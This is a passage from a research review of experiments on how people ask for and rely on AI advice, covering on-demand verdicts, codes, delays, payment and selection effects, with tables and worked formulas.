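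When participants had to ask for advice, they did so on 26.5% of the pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when advice was always shown. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.93 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.05.

The results look quite different when split by whether the AI was right and whether people asked for advice. The researchers report this breakdown as odds ratios, which convert to roughly the following percentages for an average participant and an average pair of faces.

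| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict always shown | 96% | 69% |
| On demand, participant asked | 97% | 62% |
| On demand, participant did not ask | 94% | 81% |

When the AI was right, people who had asked for its verdict did better than people who were always shown it, and people who hadn't asked did worse. When the AI was wrong, people who hadn't asked did best. The gap between 62% and 69% isn't significant, so it doesn't show that asking made people more gullible. Cognitive forcing should make people more careful with the verdict once they have it, but there is no sign of that here. Participants agreed with the AI more often after asking than when its verdict was always visible, mainly when it was right.

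People probably asked for the verdict on pairs that puzzled them and skipped it on pairs that looked easy. This selection effect complicates the comparison and would help to explain the 81%.

Comparing the two designs as a whole avoids this problem, because every pair appeared under both. On-demand advice lowered accuracy by about 0.6 of a percentage point on the pairs the AI got right, a difference that was only just significant. On the pairs the AI got wrong, accuracy was about 6.5 points higher with on-demand advice, but this difference was not significant. The AI was right on 37 of every 40 pairs, so the small loss on those and the larger gain on the other three roughly cancel out.

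With a worse AI that was wrong on a quarter of the pairs, as in the meal experiment, the same two shifts would instead raise overall accuracy by about one percentage point. This estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a worse AI, but they might notice its mistakes and ask less often, or stop asking.

There is little evidence on wrong verdicts. When the verdict was hidden until requested, the 80 participants made only 480 decisions on pairs the AI got wrong. If they requested it as often for those pairs as for the others, they saw a wrong verdict fewer than 130 times.

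### Asking for a similarity rating

In their second experiment, Kokje and colleagues always showed the AI's verdict, but showed a similarity rating only when participants pressed the key. The 77 participants learned that the AI classified any pair with a rating above 60% as a match. They could therefore use the rating to see how close the AI's decision had been, but it didn't include reasons for the decision or any details they could check against the photographs.

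People asked for the rating on only 12.6% of the pairs. They asked more often when the AI's verdict was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%), so they seem to have had some sense of when it was wrong. But wrong verdicts were so rare that even when people doubted the AI enough to press a key for the rating, it was right about 88% of the time.

This probably explains why requesting a rating was associated with lower accuracy. Participants agreed with the verdict less often after requesting a rating than when the rating was always visible. When the verdict was right, the odds of a correct answer after a request were 0.70 times the odds with an always-visible rating. Overall accuracy again did not differ between the two designs.

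Asking for advice took the same keypress in both experiments but was followed by more reliance in one and less in the other, so the effort of pressing a key can't explain how people treated the advice. The researchers suggest that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide about the faces, and for a rating when they are sceptical of a verdict they have already seen. Undecided people are ready to accept an answer, but sceptics may stay sceptical if all they get is a number with no reasons attached.

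Kokje and colleagues say in their abstract that on-demand ratings reduced over-reliance. Average accuracy on wrong verdicts was highest when people had asked for the rating, but the difference wasn't significant. The significant result was lower accuracy on right verdicts. They contrast their findings with an object-classification experiment by Papenkordt, in which people who asked for an explanation relied on the AI more. That experiment offered written reasons along with the AI's certainty, so the content of the extra information probably matters at least as much as the effort of getting it.

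*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments that added a second opinion, from a peer or another AI, to an AI's recommendation. When the second opinion was always shown, people followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. When they could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, asking reduced over-reliance in some cases without increasing under-reliance. This is more encouraging than the result for similarity ratings. A peer can correctly disagree with the AI, but a similarity rating can't contradict the AI's verdict because both come from the same calculation.

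### Advice only when person and AI disagree

The third experiment by Kokje and colleagues did not let participants choose whether to see the AI's verdict. The 86 participants judged 40 pairs with no AI, 40 with the verdict always visible, and 40 in which they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. In this last condition, seeing the verdict took no clicking or waiting, but participants had to judge every pair alone first.

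Accuracy in the disagreement design was 93.17%, compared with 92.5% for the AI alone. It was the only design in the three experiments in which people beat the AI on average. The percentages that the researchers give for each step make it possible to follow an average block of 40 pairs:

- The AI was right on 37 pairs. Participants gave the same answer at first on about 33 of them and so never saw the verdict. On the other four or so, they saw that the AI disagreed and switched to its answer 59% of the time, which left about 1.6 wrong answers.
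- The AI was wrong on 3 pairs. Participants made the same mistake on about 0.8 of a pair, so no verdict appeared. On the other 2.2, they kept their right answer 84% of the time, which gave about 1.9 right answers.

People therefore beat the AI because, on average, they correctly overrode it on 1.9 pairs and wrongly overrode it on 1.6, a gain of about one right answer in every 150 pairs. This gain is also hard to attribute to the disagreement design, because accuracy with always-shown advice was 92.3%, which was not significantly different. Accuracy was clearly higher with either design than with no advice. Participants' first answers in the disagreement design were right on about 88% of the pairs.

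When participants had to request the AI's verdict, they rejected right advice in 4.01% of all decisions, compared with 5.58% when the verdict was always shown, and accepted wrong advice in 0.9%, compared with 2.12%. But in another 1.92% of decisions, they made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its verdict. In total, they agreed with a wrong prediction in 2.82% of decisions, more than the 2.12% when the verdict was always shown.

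These percentages come from small counts. The AI was wrong on 258 decisions in each design. Participants made the AI's mistake 66 times before seeing any verdict in the disagreement design, and about 73 times when the verdict was always visible. So showing a wrong verdict seems to have caused few extra errors. Most of the errors counted as over-reliance here were probably ones people would have made anyway, because people can misjudge the same pairs as the AI.

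This may be one reason why hiding the verdict had less effect on faces than the forcing designs had on meals. In the meal experiment, a wrong suggestion cut the share of people who found the main source from 49% to 8%, so there was much more harm to prevent. There was little harm to prevent on faces, at least for this AI and these photographs.

Participants also rated their confidence after each disagreement. They were more confident when they correctly rejected wrong advice than when they accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. But when they correctly gave up a wrong answer, they were no more confident than when they made an error. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign that people are sceptical of advice once they have formed their own view. This scepticism helped participants on the few pairs where the AI was wrong, but it also led them to reject about two in five of the corrections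 they needed.

### Advice that is usually wrong

The experiments with meals and faces didn't let people say that they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that gave people that option. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few texts mention such details, so language models tend to invent them.

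The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong because following good advice is usually sensible, which makes it hard to tell over-reliance from a reasonable division of labour. They used Step 3.5 Flash but didn't tell participants the model's name. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model the question directly. In the later ones, they saw one of three answers the model had given earlier, chosen at random. Nearly all of these answers were wrong, but some were right; for example, one of the three about the turtle correctly described it as green.

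Participants had no obvious way of knowing that the AI was so unreliable. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got these questions right, apart from the one about Monica's vehicle, so someone used to models like those could reasonably have expected the AI to help. The experiments show how people behave when an AI fails on a topic they know little about, but they don't measure how much harm a typical assistant does.

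The first two experiments compared people who could ask the AI with people who had no AI. Access reduced "I don't know" answers, which included blank answers and random typing, from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. A third experiment (Study 2 in the paper) also asked people how confident they were. When no money was at stake, people who could ask the AI were more confident than people with no AI (an average of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6) but less accurate (10% of answers right, compared with 28%).

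The last two experiments come closest to testing the effect of the effort needed to get advice. In Study 3, with 843 participants, those with AI saw its answer to a question only if they requested it. In Study 4, with 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Each study had its own groups without AI. In each study, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for answering "I don't know".

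| | Study 3: no AI | Study 3: AI on request | Study 4: no AI | Study 4: AI always shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", no money at stake | 31.7% | 1.7% | 34.5% | 1.2% |
| "I don't know", money at stake | 40.7% | 7.8% | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 27.8% | 10.5% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Correct, money at stake | 26.9% | 16.0% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

"I don't know" answers nearly disappeared whether people had to ask for advice or always saw it, and they stayed rare even when a wrong answer cost money. Correct answers were slightly more common when people had to ask, by 3.3 percentage points without money at stake and 1.7 points with it.

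Marcoccia and colleagues did not randomise participants between the two studies, so these small differences may not come from the design. They recruited a separate sample for each study and barred Study 3 participants from Study 4. The groups without AI gave similar answers in both studies, which suggests that the samples were comparable. Comparing the effects of AI within each study is fairer. Without money at stake, AI advice reduced correct answers by 17.3 points when it was available on request and by 19.9 points when it was always shown. The 2.6-point gap is about the size of its standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

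People who always saw the AI's answer did little better than if they had copied it every time. They scored 7.2% when no money was at stake. Copying would have scored about 6%, or 11% if the researchers accepted "white" for a football kit that the AI once described as white with dark blue trim.

Money at stake made people use the AI more critically. In Study 3, it reduced the average number of questions on which people requested advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised correct answers from 10.5% to 16.0%. Accuracy may have risen because people saw less of the wrong advice. In Study 4, where the advice was always shown, money still raised correct answers from 7.2% to 14.3%, so people must have rejected more of it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found much the same with larger bonuses for solving mazes.

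The researchers did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere. But in these two studies, money made no clear difference to how often the groups without AI answered correctly, and it should have helped them too if it had mainly sent people to a search engine. Money at stake therefore seems to have changed how people treated the advice they saw, while having to click for advice had no noticeable effect on this.

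### Why the same click can matter more or less

Requiring a click to see advice can't change much if people nearly always click. When no money was at stake, participants in the film experiment asked for advice on 5.27 of the six questions, or 88%, so they saw almost as much wrong advice as people who were always shown it. Participants in the face experiment asked for it on only 26.5% of pairs.

If a click affects only whether people see the advice and not how they treat it, the difference between the two designs should be roughly

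$$\Delta = (1 - r) \times (a_{alone} - a_{shown})$$

$r$ is the request rate, and $a_{alone}$ and $a_{shown}$ are people's accuracy without and with the advice on the cases where they don't request it. When no money was at stake, people didn't request advice on about 12% of the film questions. Their accuracy on those questions was about 28% alone and 7% with the advice always shown, so the formula gives a gain of about 2.5 percentage points in correct answers from having to ask. The observed difference was 3.3 points. With money at stake, the formula gives 3.1 points and the observed difference was 1.7.

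These figures are rough, since they compare separate samples and assume that people skipped advice on questions of average difficulty. They probably skipped it on questions they felt able to answer. Still, the small advantage of on-demand advice is about what one would expect if people saw slightly less wrong advice and thought no harder about the advice they did see.

The same calculation gives a different result for faces. Judging by the disagreement experiment, people were right on about 88% of pairs alone and 92% when the AI's verdicts were always shown. Participants who had to press a key to see the verdict skipped it on nearly three-quarters of the pairs. Skipping that many at random should have lowered their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The estimated loss was less than half a point, and the pessimistic end of the confidence interval implies a loss of only about one point.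 Participants must have skipped mostly pairs where the verdict would not have helped.

One keypress or click is about the same effort in both tasks, so the effort of a single request can't explain the difference in request rates. The likeliest explanation is that people ask when they expect the help to be worth the effort. Most people can see whether two faces look alike, and they were usually right without help. Hardly anyone remembers what is on the bow of the pirate ship in a film about Asterix and Obelix, and without AI about a third of the answers were "I don't know", so almost any answer would seem worth a click. The number of cases may also have mattered, since pressing a key for 80 pairs of faces is more tedious than clicking for six questions. The tasks differ in too many ways to say how much each of these contributed.

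Requiring a click therefore does little to stop people from getting advice on questions where they feel ignorant. They are also least able to notice wrong advice on those questions. For example, someone who has no idea what Monica drives can't tell that a Fiat is the wrong answer. Requiring more effort might keep them from seeing more of the wrong advice, but if the AI were usually right, it would also keep them from seeing advice they needed.

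The missing request rate in the meal experiment matters for the same reason. If participants rarely pressed the button, the on-demand design could have reduced over-reliance just because they saw fewer wrong suggestions. If they pressed it for most meals, as people did for most film questions, a large fall in over-reliance would have to come from closer checking. People without AI found the meal task hard and were right about the main source less than half the time, which would encourage requests, but people low in Need for Cognition may not have asked even when they were struggling.

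## Experiments that make advice harder, slower or dearer to get

Clicking a button is about the smallest obstacle a designer can put in front of advice. Researchers have also tested larger ones. Having to type a code, confirm a request or pay reduced how often people got advice, but waits of up to 20 seconds did not. There is less evidence on how these obstacles affect the way people treat advice once they have it. Some of that evidence shows that people who paid for advice followed it more closely, which should worry designers who hope that obstacles encourage thought.

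### Typing a code

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) made advice take progressively more effort to get. In their City Manager Game, 69 people taking part for a university course acted as city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In each round they made a first forecast, could see advice, and then made a final forecast, which counted for 75% of the score.

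Twelve of the rounds tested access. Participants always saw a recommendation that the game attributed to the city's own AI system. In the first two rounds they also saw one from a "personal AI", described as an outside assistant. In the other ten they could either skip this second recommendation or try to unlock it by typing a code correctly within a time limit. The researchers had set all the recommendations in advance, so participants weren't using a live AI.

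| Code length | Time limit | Tried to get the advice | Got the advice | Success rate of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 10 seconds | 53.6% | 50.7% | 95% |
| 6 characters | 10 seconds | 49.3% | 43.5% | 88% |
| 8 characters | 10 seconds | 45.7% | 39.9% | 87% |
| 10 characters | 10 seconds | 42.8% | 29.7% | 69% |
| 10 characters | 8 seconds | 42.0% | 19.6% | 47% |

Participants got the advice in 24.6% of rounds with ten-character codes, less than half the rate with four characters. Fewer attempts account for about two-fifths of this fall, and failed attempts account for the rest. If attempts had succeeded as often as they did with four characters, people would have got the advice in about 40% of these rounds. People tried almost as often under the eight-second limit as under the ten-second one (58 times compared with 59), but 31 of the 58 attempts failed, so how often they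 saw the advice understates their interest in it.

Even with the shortest code, people did not see the advice in half the rounds, while adding six more characters reduced attempts by only about 11 percentage points. This resembles Gray and Fu's finding that a slight effort can have a large effect. However, the game had no condition in which a single click revealed the advice, so it's unclear how many people wanted a second recommendation at all, given that they already had one from the city's system.

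A bigger problem is that everyone got the shortest codes first and the longest last. The forecasting problems also changed each round, and people learned the right answer after every one. Attempts may have fallen because people got bored, found the later problems easier or decided the personal AI wasn't much use.

Many participants also seem to have settled on a policy instead of deciding afresh each round. If everyone had been equally likely to get the advice in each of the two rounds with four-character codes, about 17 people would have seen it in neither round, 34 in one and 18 in both, but the actual numbers were 28, 12 and 29. Typing speed explains little of this difference, because nearly all attempts at four-character codes succeeded. Over all ten rounds with codes, 20 people never saw the advice and three saw it every time.

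The game provides little evidence about how effort affects accuracy. Across the twelve rounds, the average error fell by 37% between the first and final forecasts, from 55.8 to 35.3. It fell by 34% in an earlier part of the game where all the advice appeared automatically. Liu and Sinchaisri combine all code lengths into one figure for the twelve rounds, and participants could improve their forecasts using the city's recommendation alone. The researchers measured how much weight people gave to advice only in rounds where it appeared automatically, so their results concern how effort affects access to advice. Someone who had typed ten characters to get the advice may have treated it differently from someone who received it automatically.

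### A second button and a reminder

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, made people confirm that they wanted advice, but only on subjects where they seemed to know more than the AI. The study recruited 100 people in the US to answer 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, elementary mathematics, high-school computer science and high-school biology. Everyone could press a button to have a language model highlight an answer.

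Participants first took a quiz with five questions on each subject. In one group, those who outscored the model on a subject had to press a second button to see each of its answers on that subject. They were asked in a message whether they really wanted to see the prediction, and were shown how many questions out of ten they and the model were each expected to get right. Of the 53 people in this group, the extra step applied to 49 in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy, 12 in computer science and none in biology.

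This group looked at the model's answers significantly less often than the other group on all four subjects, including biology. Accuracy did not change significantly.

Nobody had to make a second click in biology, so that effort can't explain the fall there. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may have generalised from reminders that the model was weak on other subjects, or become more confident in their own knowledge. Participants' ratings fit both explanations. The group with the obstacle gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy on every subject and tended to give higher estimates of their own accuracy.

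Those beliefs probably also explain part of the fall on the other subjects, since someone who believes the message has no reason to ask for advice, even when asking takes no effort. The message could also be wrong, because a person who would get 60% of questions right in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four right on a five-question quiz. A second button without any message would have tested the effect of effort better.

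Collins and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in over-reliance, but they measured how often people looked at the model's answers, not how often they followed wrong ones. Some participants said they had clicked out of curiosity or to double-check an answer, and losing those clicks would make little difference to accuracy. The fall in clicks in biology is more worrying because nobody had outscored the model on that quiz, so ignoring its answers was probably riskiest there.

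### Optional and compulsory conversations

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a much larger experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation. The analysis covers 3,793 adults in the UK and US, who answered questions designed to provoke well-known biases. Each question had two versions that differed in a detail that shouldn't matter. In one question, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting, and a library then offered them a better room for free. Half were told they had already paid a non-refundable $300 for the hotel room, and the other half only a $30 deposit. The difference in how many people kept the hotel room measures the sunk cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because of money already spent.

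One group had no AI. A second could click to chat with "Pip", an assistant running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, or answer without it. A third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. A fourth also had to send a message, but Pip had instructions to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. BIT calls the third group "shown", but writing a message takes some effort, so the advice was compulsory rather than displayed beside the question.

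| Difference between the two versions, in percentage points | No AI | Click to chat | Compulsory chat | Compulsory chat, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: kept the hotel room | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias: switched to the worse route | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy: gave up the cheap subscription | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

In the outcome question, participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by the more reliable of two routes and either arriving on time or getting stuck behind a truck. Outcome bias would lead them to abandon the better route because of one unlucky trip. Compulsory chats significantly reduced both this bias and the sunk cost bias. The reductions in the click group were smaller and could be due to chance.

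The decoy question had the opposite result. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the expensive bundle. Pip could recognise the decoy and warn that it pushed people towards the bundle, but still recommend the bundle as the logical choice. The decoy drew 30% of participants away from the cheap option when they had to consult Pip, compared with 18% when consulting it was optional and 10% without AI.

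On all three questions, the click group's result fell between those for no AI and compulsory chat. The same was true when participants estimated how many babies are born in the US each day after seeing a random starting number, either 100 or 50,000. Seeing 50,000 rather than 100 raised the median guess by about 24,000 without AI, about 10,000 in the click group and 2,000 or less with compulsory chat.

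We would expect this pattern if the click affected only how many people saw the advice. Optional access would then preserve part of the benefit of good advice and part of the harm of bad advice. BIT's main results don't include how many people in the click group used Pip. If Pip influenced people who chose to chat as much as those who had to, the effect sizes imply that roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the group used it, depending on the question. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some difference in how people treated the advice.

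The reflective group had to put in at least as much effort as the other compulsory group, but the reflective version did not significantly reduce any of the biases in the table. Both groups took a median of just under ten minutes. Getting an answer from Pip seems to have mattered more than the effort of contacting it. The reflective version did make participants more consistent on one pair of moral dilemmas about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. When BIT removed the AI and asked new questions about sunk costs and decoys, the groups did not differ significantly.

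All of these comparisons are uncertain because many people quit. The share who finished was 94% without AI, 83% in the click group, 70% with compulsory chat and 65% with reflective chat. Those who stayed were younger and less likely to have jobs than those who left. BIT calculated the worst case and found that several effects might shrink substantially or even reverse. The dropout is also evidence about the effort of getting advice, since some people probably quit rather than write messages to a chatbot.

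### Waiting for an answer

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) explored whether slowing an algorithm down could help people judge it. They argue that a fast response is a sensible goal for a word processor but perhaps not for an algorithm that helps someone decide whether to grant parole. Their main result, given in the title, is evidence that a delay can improve how people treat advice and not just reduce how often they see it, because judging an algorithm more accurately should help people reject its mistakes.

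But people don't necessarily use a delay to think. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people in the US a chatbot running GPT-4o. Some participants created new material, such as a slogan, and others evaluated something or gave advice, such as how to improve a draft email to a friend. The chatbot began to answer 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each message, depending on the group. Unlike the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, this wait followed a request, so participants could wait less by asking less often.

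Participants who waited longer for the chatbot's replies did not ask significantly less often, and they copied its text about as much. Their workload ratings on NASA-TLX did not differ significantly. Participants sent an average of 6.2 messages over three creative tasks and 5.1 over three advice tasks, so a 20-second wait added less than two minutes over three tasks compared with a 2-second wait, in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. As with Kirlik's autopilot, the burden of getting help depends on the size of the job, and here that burden was small.

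Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for instance to plan the next question. Another 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Participants who waited longer rated the answers as more thoughtful, at 6.09 out of 7 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20, compared with 5.76 after 2 seconds. Compared with the 2-second wait, usefulness ratings were significantly higher after 9 seconds but not after 20.

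*Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, an article from the researchers' university, NYU Tandon, warns that people might trust slower systems too much, which would be the opposite of what designers want from a delay. But Tan and colleagues found that trust ratings did not change significantly with the wait, and they could not measure whether people accepted more mistakes because the tasks had no right answers.

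Waiting can also make people trust an algorithm less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) attributes this to how hard people think the task is. They think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they take a slow answer as a sign of effort and quality only when it comes from a human. People may judge a slow chatbot less harshly because they expect good writing to take thought.

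Real users stop asking when waits are long enough. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and can vote for the better answer. Longer answers take longer to write, so they compared each answer's time with the usual time for that model and length. They also examined days when a model's provider was busy, which slowed its answers for reasons unrelated to the question.

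Doubling the wait reduced the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%. Most of the drop was in the slowest fifth of conversations, where waits were typically about one to two minutes. Doubling the wait made hardly any difference in the other four-fifths, where waits were typically 10 to 40 seconds. The small effect at shorter waits fits the experiment by Tan and colleagues, whose longest wait was 20 seconds. However, Tan and colleagues measured the time to the first word, while Chen and colleagues measured the time to the last. Website visitors could also leave at any time, while the experiment's participants had tasks to finish.

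Longer waits did not detectably change which answer visitors voted for, but the way an answer appeared had a large effect. To save money, the website sometimes replayed a stored answer almost instantly instead of having the model write a new one on screen. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when visitors watched the model write it and only 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. Because the text was identical, this suggests that a better impression after a delay is not a sign that people checked the answer more closely.

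### Paying for advice

The clearest evidence that charging for advice changes how people treat it comes from an experiment with human advisers. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked 73 students to guess the dates of events in US history. For each of two sets of 15 questions, the students first answered alone, then answered again with the option of seeing another student's guess for each question. The advice was free for one set and cost $4 for the other. Each guess within ten years of the right date earned 40 cents.

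Making people pay reduced the share who took the advice from 95% to 56%. Gino measured its influence with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

$$w = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first guess}|}$$

A student who first guesses 1950, then gets advice of 1970 and settles on 1965 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. The average weight was 0.46 for free advice and 0.72 for paid advice.

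Selection could bias this comparison, since people who pay for advice may need it more. Gino checked for this in several ways. Buyers were about as confident in their first guesses as non-buyers, judging by the range of dates they considered plausible. The 41 buyers also gave free advice a weight of only about 0.4, much less than they gave paid advice.

A second experiment removed the choice. All 88 participants received advice on both sets of questions and had to pay for it on one set. They gave free advice an average weight of 0.42 and paid advice an average weight of 0.62. Because everyone saw the advice, the cost must have affected how they used it.

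Neither of the main theories about obstacles predicts this. If a cost acts only as a price, it shouldn't matter once people have paid it. If it triggers analytical thinking, people should become more selective, but these participants had no feedback and little basis for telling good guesses from bad, and they gave the advice more weight. Gino attributes this to the sunk cost bias, since ignoring advice after paying for it feels like a waste.

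Following the advice more closely probably did not help. The advisers knew no more than the participants on average, so the best general strategy was to give the advice a weight of about 0.5. If the two guesses have independent errors of the same typical size, combining them multiplies that size by

$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}$$

At the average weights people gave advice in the first experiment, free advice would reduce the typical error by 29% and paid advice by 23%. In the second, the reductions would be 28% and 27%. Giving advice more weight would help if the adviser knew more than the person asking, as an AI might, but it would also make people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

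These findings may not carry over to AI. Participants paid once for a whole set of advice, which is closer to a subscription than to a charge for each request. People who have worked through a code or a long wait to get advice might also feel that ignoring it would be a waste, but none of the experiments on codes and waits tested this directly. Gino's result also needs independent replication. Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a page about where the data in Gino's paper came from, has no statement from Gino.

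## Who asks for advice, when, and how far they follow it

People mostly ask for advice when they doubt their own answer, and that doubt also makes them more likely to accept what the AI recommends. In records of requests, the effect of asking is therefore mixed up with differences in who asks and which cases they ask about. Researchers can separate these by randomly assigning who sees the advice or whether it is correct. The few studies that do this suggest that people who ask already differ from those who don't, and that comparing the two groups can greatly exaggerate the effect of advice.

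### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose Emma judges 100 cases on which the AI's answer differs from her first impression. She feels sure about 60 of them and unsure about 40. When she sees the AI's answer, she adopts it in a quarter of the cases she feels sure about and three-quarters of the others.

| | Advice seen | Advice followed | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shown | 100 | 15 + 30 = 45 | 45% |
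| On demand, and Emma asks only when unsure | 40 | 30 | 75% |

Emma treats every case exactly as before. She seems to follow advice much more readily when she has asked for it only because the button leaves out the cases where she would usually have ignored the AI.

There is some evidence that people behave like Emma. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), after allowing for whether each answer was right. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Still, the selection effect could easily explain why the face-matchers in the experiment by Kokje and colleagues agreed with the AI more often after asking for its verdict.

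### An experiment that would isolate asking

Experimenters could let people ask for advice but decide at random whether to show it, regardless of who asked. They could then measure how well people do without advice on the cases where they want it, and how much advice would help or hurt them on the cases where they don't ask.

To find out whether asking changes how people treat advice, the experiment would also need some randomly chosen cases with no button, where the advice appears automatically. If asking changes nothing, then

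$$f_{auto} = r \times f_{asked} + (1 - r) \times f_{unasked}$$

Here $r$ is the request rate, and the three $f$ terms are the shares of advice that people follow when it appears automatically, when they ask for it, and when they see it despite choosing not to ask. Emma asks on 40% of cases, so the right-hand side is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 25%, or 45%, the same as when advice appears automatically. If asking made her more careful and she followed only 60% of the advice she requested, the right-hand side would be 39%. Dividing the 6-point difference by the request rate gives the effect of asking, which is 15 points.

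The experimenters should do this calculation separately for right and wrong advice. If asking makes people think, they should follow wrong advice less often without following right advice less often. The method assumes that people who chose not to ask, but are shown advice anyway, treat it as they would automatic advice. This assumption would be wrong if the unrequested advice annoyed them, or if deciding not to ask had made them more committed to their own answer.

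### Confidence and requests

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) examined asking for advice and following it in separate studies. In Study 1, 200 people in the US planned four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They could then get a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, which took two clicks and a two-second wait. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

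Participants requested advice on 81% of the events. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked every time and 16 never did. The odds of a request were about five times as high with each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI, and about one-fifth as high with each standard deviation increase in self-confidence. These associations fit the trade-off view.

Confidence predicted how closely people followed the advice much less strongly. The researchers scored each plan's similarity to the AI's text from 0 to 1. Among people who had asked for advice, similarity was only 0.03 lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in self-confidence, and 0.02 higher for the same increase in confidence in the AI. These relationships may be stronger than they appear, because few people with high self-confidence and low confidence in the AI asked for advice.

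At the end of the study, participants answered general questions about themselves and AI. People who thought they were good at planning events had asked for less advice, and those who thought the AI was helpful had asked for more, but none of these ratings clearly predicted how closely people followed the advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people decide whether to ask based on their general beliefs, then decide how much of the advice to use based on their judgment of the advice itself. That seems plausible, since people who can read the advice have less need to rely on a general opinion about AI.

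The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, however, because the helpfulness question asked whether the AI had helped with the plans in the experiment, and someone who had never asked for advice would naturally give a low rating. When the researchers entered all the ratings together, views of how good AI is at planning events, or how accurate it is in general, added no clear predictive value. How often people used AI in daily life showed the opposite pattern. It was unrelated to how often they requested advice but was associated with slightly closer copying.

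An earlier study of more than 1,100 online workers divided advice-taking in a similar way, into "activation" (whether people heed the advice at all) and "integration" (how much they then use it). In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) compared responses to identical suggestions attributed to an AI or to other people. Participants' beliefs about whether humans or AI were better at a task affected whether they heeded the advice, but once they did, they used it to much the same extent whatever its source.

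### What random assignment changed

In Study 2, Colombatto and colleagues assigned people at random to get advice or not, instead of letting them choose. They gave 146 people the AI's advice on two of the four events and gave another 154 people none. They also deleted three important steps from each of the AI's plans, up from one in Study 1, to see whether people would notice.

| | Study 1: people chose | Study 2: assigned at random |
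|---|---|---|
| Steps of a model plan covered, with advice | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| Steps of a model plan covered, without advice | 27.4% | 43.5% |
| Deleted steps included, with advice | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| Deleted steps included, without advice | 30.5% | 24.7% |
| Plans more than 80% similar to the advice | 53% | 25% |

In Study 1, where people chose whether to get advice, plans written with advice were about 28 percentage points more complete than plans written without it. When advice was randomly assigned, the difference was 12 points. Most of the gap between these two estimates comes from the people without advice. Those who had turned it down wrote much less complete plans than those who were never offered it, despite being more confident in themselves. Some may have just wanted to finish quickly. Advice also made people more likely to leave out the deleted steps, by about 7 points when it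 was randomly assigned, compared with a 15-point difference when people chose.

The figures for copying are harder to explain. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people who seek advice are more inclined to hand over the whole task, but that can't be the full explanation. In Study 1, people requested advice on 81% of events and nearly copied it in 53% of those cases, or 43% of all events. If asking had no effect on copying, giving everyone the advice should have produced near-copies on at least 43% of events, even if nobody copied advice they would not have requested, but the actual figure was 25%.

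Asking may have made people copy more, much as paying for advice made Gino's students follow it more closely, which would be the opposite of what cognitive forcing is meant to do. But Study 2 participants had also planned one event alone before they saw any advice, which may have got them used to writing their own plans, and the advice they saw was less complete. The two studies also used separate samples, recruited months apart. The difference in copying is therefore weak evidence about the effect of asking, though it is a reason to run the proper experiment.

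### Second opinions on request

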